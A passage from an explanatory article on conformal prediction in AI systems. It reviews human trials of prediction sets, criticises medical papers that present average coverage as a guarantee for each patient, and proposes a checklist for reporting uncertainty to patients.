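Participants chose from the sets at close to the stated coverage rate, but coverage was a poor guide to their accuracy. On the emotions task, the sets contained the right answer 92% of the time and participants chose from them 92% of the time, but only 59% of their answers were right. People who saw the model's top three answers were right 55% of the time. The model's top answer was right 67% of the time, so participants would have done better to accept it. The model alone also beat people with conformal sets on the names task, but not on the objects task. These models were small even for 2024, so the comparison could be quite different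 with today's systems.

Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up on the emotions task, the researchers used the same model but enlarged the average set from 2.49 to 2.77 answers. Accuracy fell from 59% to 57%, mainly because fewer sets had only one answer.

A second trial, with 600 participants, raises a problem for developers who calibrate each group separately. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify occupations from photographs or short biographies, and emotions from recordings. They compared ordinary conformal sets with sets that had equal coverage for different groups, such as younger and older people in the photographs.

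Equalising coverage made the benefits less equal on all three tasks. For the photographs, it reduced the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but increased the gap in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. Compared with having no help, participants' odds of being right about older people were 1.08 times as high with ordinary sets and 0.91 times as high with equal-coverage sets, so the equal-coverage sets may have made participants less accurate. The result for older people was not statistically significant on its own, but the pattern was consistent across the tasks. The researchers recommend equalising set sizes instead.

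Separate calibration would give the rare-disease patient a longer list of drugs, which might not help her if she had to choose one herself. The higher coverage would be useful if a pharmacist could check every drug on the list. Participants in the trial had to choose one answer and couldn't ask anyone, so the trial doesn't show whether the longer list or the higher coverage would matter more in practice.

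There is some evidence that prediction sets help cardiologists interpret recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), the sets improved diagnoses, particularly in complex cases (d = 0.53) and for cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (d = 0.67).

### Average coverage presented as personal advice

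Some medical papers present average coverage as if it applied to each patient. One is a 2023 commentary in *Nature Medicine* by Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*. The researchers object that a tool with good average accuracy can't reliably answer a patient who asks, "Are you sure?" They propose conformal prediction, which they say provides "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". A patient with a headache would get a personal list of possible diagnoses, guaranteed to contain the true one with, say, 95% confidence.

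The blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (Hullman, 2024) uses this commentary as an example of a common misconception. The list depends on the patient, but the 95% is an average over patients, the same kind of population-level figure that the commentary criticises.

Suppose 5% of headache patients have a dangerous condition and the rest have either migraine or tension headaches. A system that gave everyone the list "migraine or tension headache" would have 95% coverage and miss every dangerous case. Banerji and colleagues note that developers can adapt the method to give serious conditions more weight. But the ordinary 95% guarantee doesn't require this, so a doctor who relied on that guarantee could send home every patient with the dangerous condition.

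Some of the same researchers were more cautious in *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), which describes the statistical frameworks for personalised assessments as "currently incomplete". Other papers still apply coverage guarantees to individual cases. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that if a 95% set contains diseases B and D, the disease is one of the two with 95% probability. A December 2025 paper on skin lesions, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, correctly describes the guarantee as marginal but adds that the method gives an uncertainty bound "for each individual". An August 2026 paper on lung cancer, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, calls for models to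 convey how much confidence a prediction warrants for the individual patient, and offers a coverage guarantee as the solution.

Hullman also warns against dismissing all conformal prediction just because its simplest form has only marginal coverage. Developers who guarantee coverage for particular groups or diagnoses should tell users which ones.

### What to report with one answer

Suppose the health service calibrated its system on 1,000 questions in March 2026 and tested it on another 1,000. Its replies contained a safe painkiller for 760 of the 800 routine questions and 140 of the 200 about rare diseases. A report to accompany the patient's reply should cover seven points:

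1. **The event.** The developer states exactly what counts as a success and who judged it. Here, a success is a reply that includes at least one painkiller that a pharmacist considers safe for the person asking. This doesn't mean that every drug in the reply is safe.
2. **What the probability averages over.** The 90% guarantee averages over all questions and over repeated calibrations. The 70% is the success rate on the rare-disease test questions after one calibration.
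3. **The groups checked.** Each rate needs a sample size and a margin of error. With 140 successes in 200 questions, the true rate for rare diseases is probably between 63% and 76%. For the patient's narrower group, people over 65 asking about painkillers for a rare disease, three successes in four questions are compatible with anything from 19% to 99%. Riley, Martin and colleagues similarly argue in the *BMJ* that medical risk estimates for individuals should come with their uncertainty. The developer should also name important groups that it didn't check.
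4. **The size and date of the calibration set.** With 1,000 independent questions and a 90% target, 95% of calibrations give coverage above 88.4%, provided that nothing has changed since March.
5. **The system settings.** These include the model version, the temperature and the documents the system can retrieve, both at calibration and now.
6. **Known mismatches.** Rare-disease questions have risen from 20% to 60% of the total, so overall coverage is now about 80%, even if the rate for each group is the same as before.
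7. **What happens when the service withholds an answer.** Users need to know who will deal with their question and whether the published rates include withheld answers. In this example, the service answered every test question, but now sends a question to a pharmacist if the model is too uncertain.

Most of this can go on a linked page, but the reply itself needs enough detail to prevent a misreading. A misleading statement would be:

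> Drug A is safe for you. 90% guaranteed.

An accurate one would be:

> We don't know whether drug A is safe for you. When we tested this system in March 2026, its replies included a safe painkiller for 140 of 200 questions about rare diseases (70%). We haven't separately tested replies that name only one drug. We now receive more questions about rare diseases, and they may be harder than the ones we tested. We recommend asking a pharmacist before you take this drug. If we can't give you an answer, we will send your question to a pharmacist.

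Given the costs at the start of this section, a patient who believed the first statement would expect to break even by taking drug A. If the 70% rate also holds for replies that name one drug, patients who take the named drug without checking lose an average of 2 units each.
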